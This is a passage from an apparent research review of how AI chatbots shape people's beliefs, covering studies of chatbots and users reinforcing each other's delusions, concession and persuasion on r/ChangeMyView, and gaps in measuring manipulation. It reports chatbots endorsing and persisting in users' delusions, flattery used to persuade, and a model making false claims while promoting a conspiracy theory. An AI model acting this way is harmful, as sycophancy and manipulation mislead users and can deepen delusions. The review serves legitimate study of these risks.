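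| Source of influence | Turns until half the influence of a message fades | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 times |
| User's own earlier messages | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot's own earlier messages | 2.5 | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot at first, but the effect soon faded. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already said, which Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out. If the estimates are right, reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because a chatbot would also need to be able to abandon a delusion it had already endorsed.

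The analysis supports mutual validation, but cannot prove that chatbots caused these users' delusions. It shows that chatbots' delusional messages help to predict users' later ones, but a third factor, such as the topic of conversation, could be driving both. The labelling method could also exaggerate the influence. The model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so a delusional reply from a chatbot might have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. For about a third of the user messages it labelled as delusional, most human raters disagreed.

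Everyone in the sample had become deluded and chosen to share their logs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens among ordinary users. There was also no comparison group of people who had similar conversations without coming to harm. The labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Mehta and colleagues did not model what happened when chatbots disagreed with users, so their results do not show whether disagreement would have helped. They considered it unethical to run an experiment that deliberately prolonged people's delusions, so stronger evidence will be hard to get.

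### Shared assumptions in human debates

Conceding a point is not always sycophantic, and it can help people reason together. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia argue that people who see the same evidence may still disagree because their background assumptions differ, such as whether a source is reliable. Persuading them then depends on bringing those assumptions closer together.

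In their mathematical argument, two people think a claim is 80% likely to be true if its source is reliable and 20% likely otherwise. One thinks the source is 90% likely to be reliable and the other thinks 30%, so they put the claim at 74% and 38%. The 36-point gap is their 60-point disagreement about the source multiplied by 0.6, the difference the source's reliability makes to the claim's probability. If they come to agree about the source, they will agree about the claim, even if they are both wrong about the source.

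Freeborn and colleagues looked for this pattern in 3,051 debates on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. A language model labelled the strategies in each reply. Conceding a point was the best predictor of a change of mind, with a coefficient of +0.86 in their regression, followed by showing empathy at +0.39. Deflecting (−0.48), challenging the person's assumptions (−0.37) and using logic and evidence (−0.16) predicted a lower chance of a change of mind.

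The last result seems to conflict with the political experiments, in which supplying facts worked best. But Hackenburg and colleagues assigned strategies at random, whereas people on the forum chose their own and may have used more evidence against opponents who were harder to persuade. The labels also record only whether a reply used evidence, not how good the evidence was. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that politeness, reply length or the choice of topics could also explain the results. The forum's records don't show whether people who changed their minds moved towards the truth.

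An AI could use the same approach to inform or mislead people. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success in their experiments. A sincere concession gives the other person accurate information about where they agree, while flattery may not. An evaluator who saw only the words might not be able to tell a sincere concession from flattery.

### What researchers have measured for each criterion

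| Criterion | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How far people's stated beliefs move towards the AI's assigned position | How close people's beliefs are to the AI's own |
| Correctness | The accuracy of the AI's claims, and of people's answers where the right answer is known | How people's beliefs compare with everything the AI knew |
| Decision | Donations, petitions, investments and intentions to share posts | Whether these choices served people's own goals |
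| Process | How often the AI uses false claims or manipulative tactics | Whether people would accept the influence once they understood the method |

The gap for the agreement criterion arises because researchers usually told the AI what to argue, so its stated position was a poor guide to what it believed. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that the two can differ, since the same model made far fewer false claims when researchers told it to be accurate. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, it may have been moving people towards its stated position and away from its belief.

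The decision criterion has the least evidence. Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people would give up part of a bonus to invest it, donate it or try a supplement. But the funds, charities and supplements were fictitious, and the options traded risk against reward, so no single choice was right for everyone. A more direct test would pay participants according to how good their decisions were, and compare those who had the AI's help with those who decided alone. The questions that Jones and colleagues used would suit such a test because each has a right answer.
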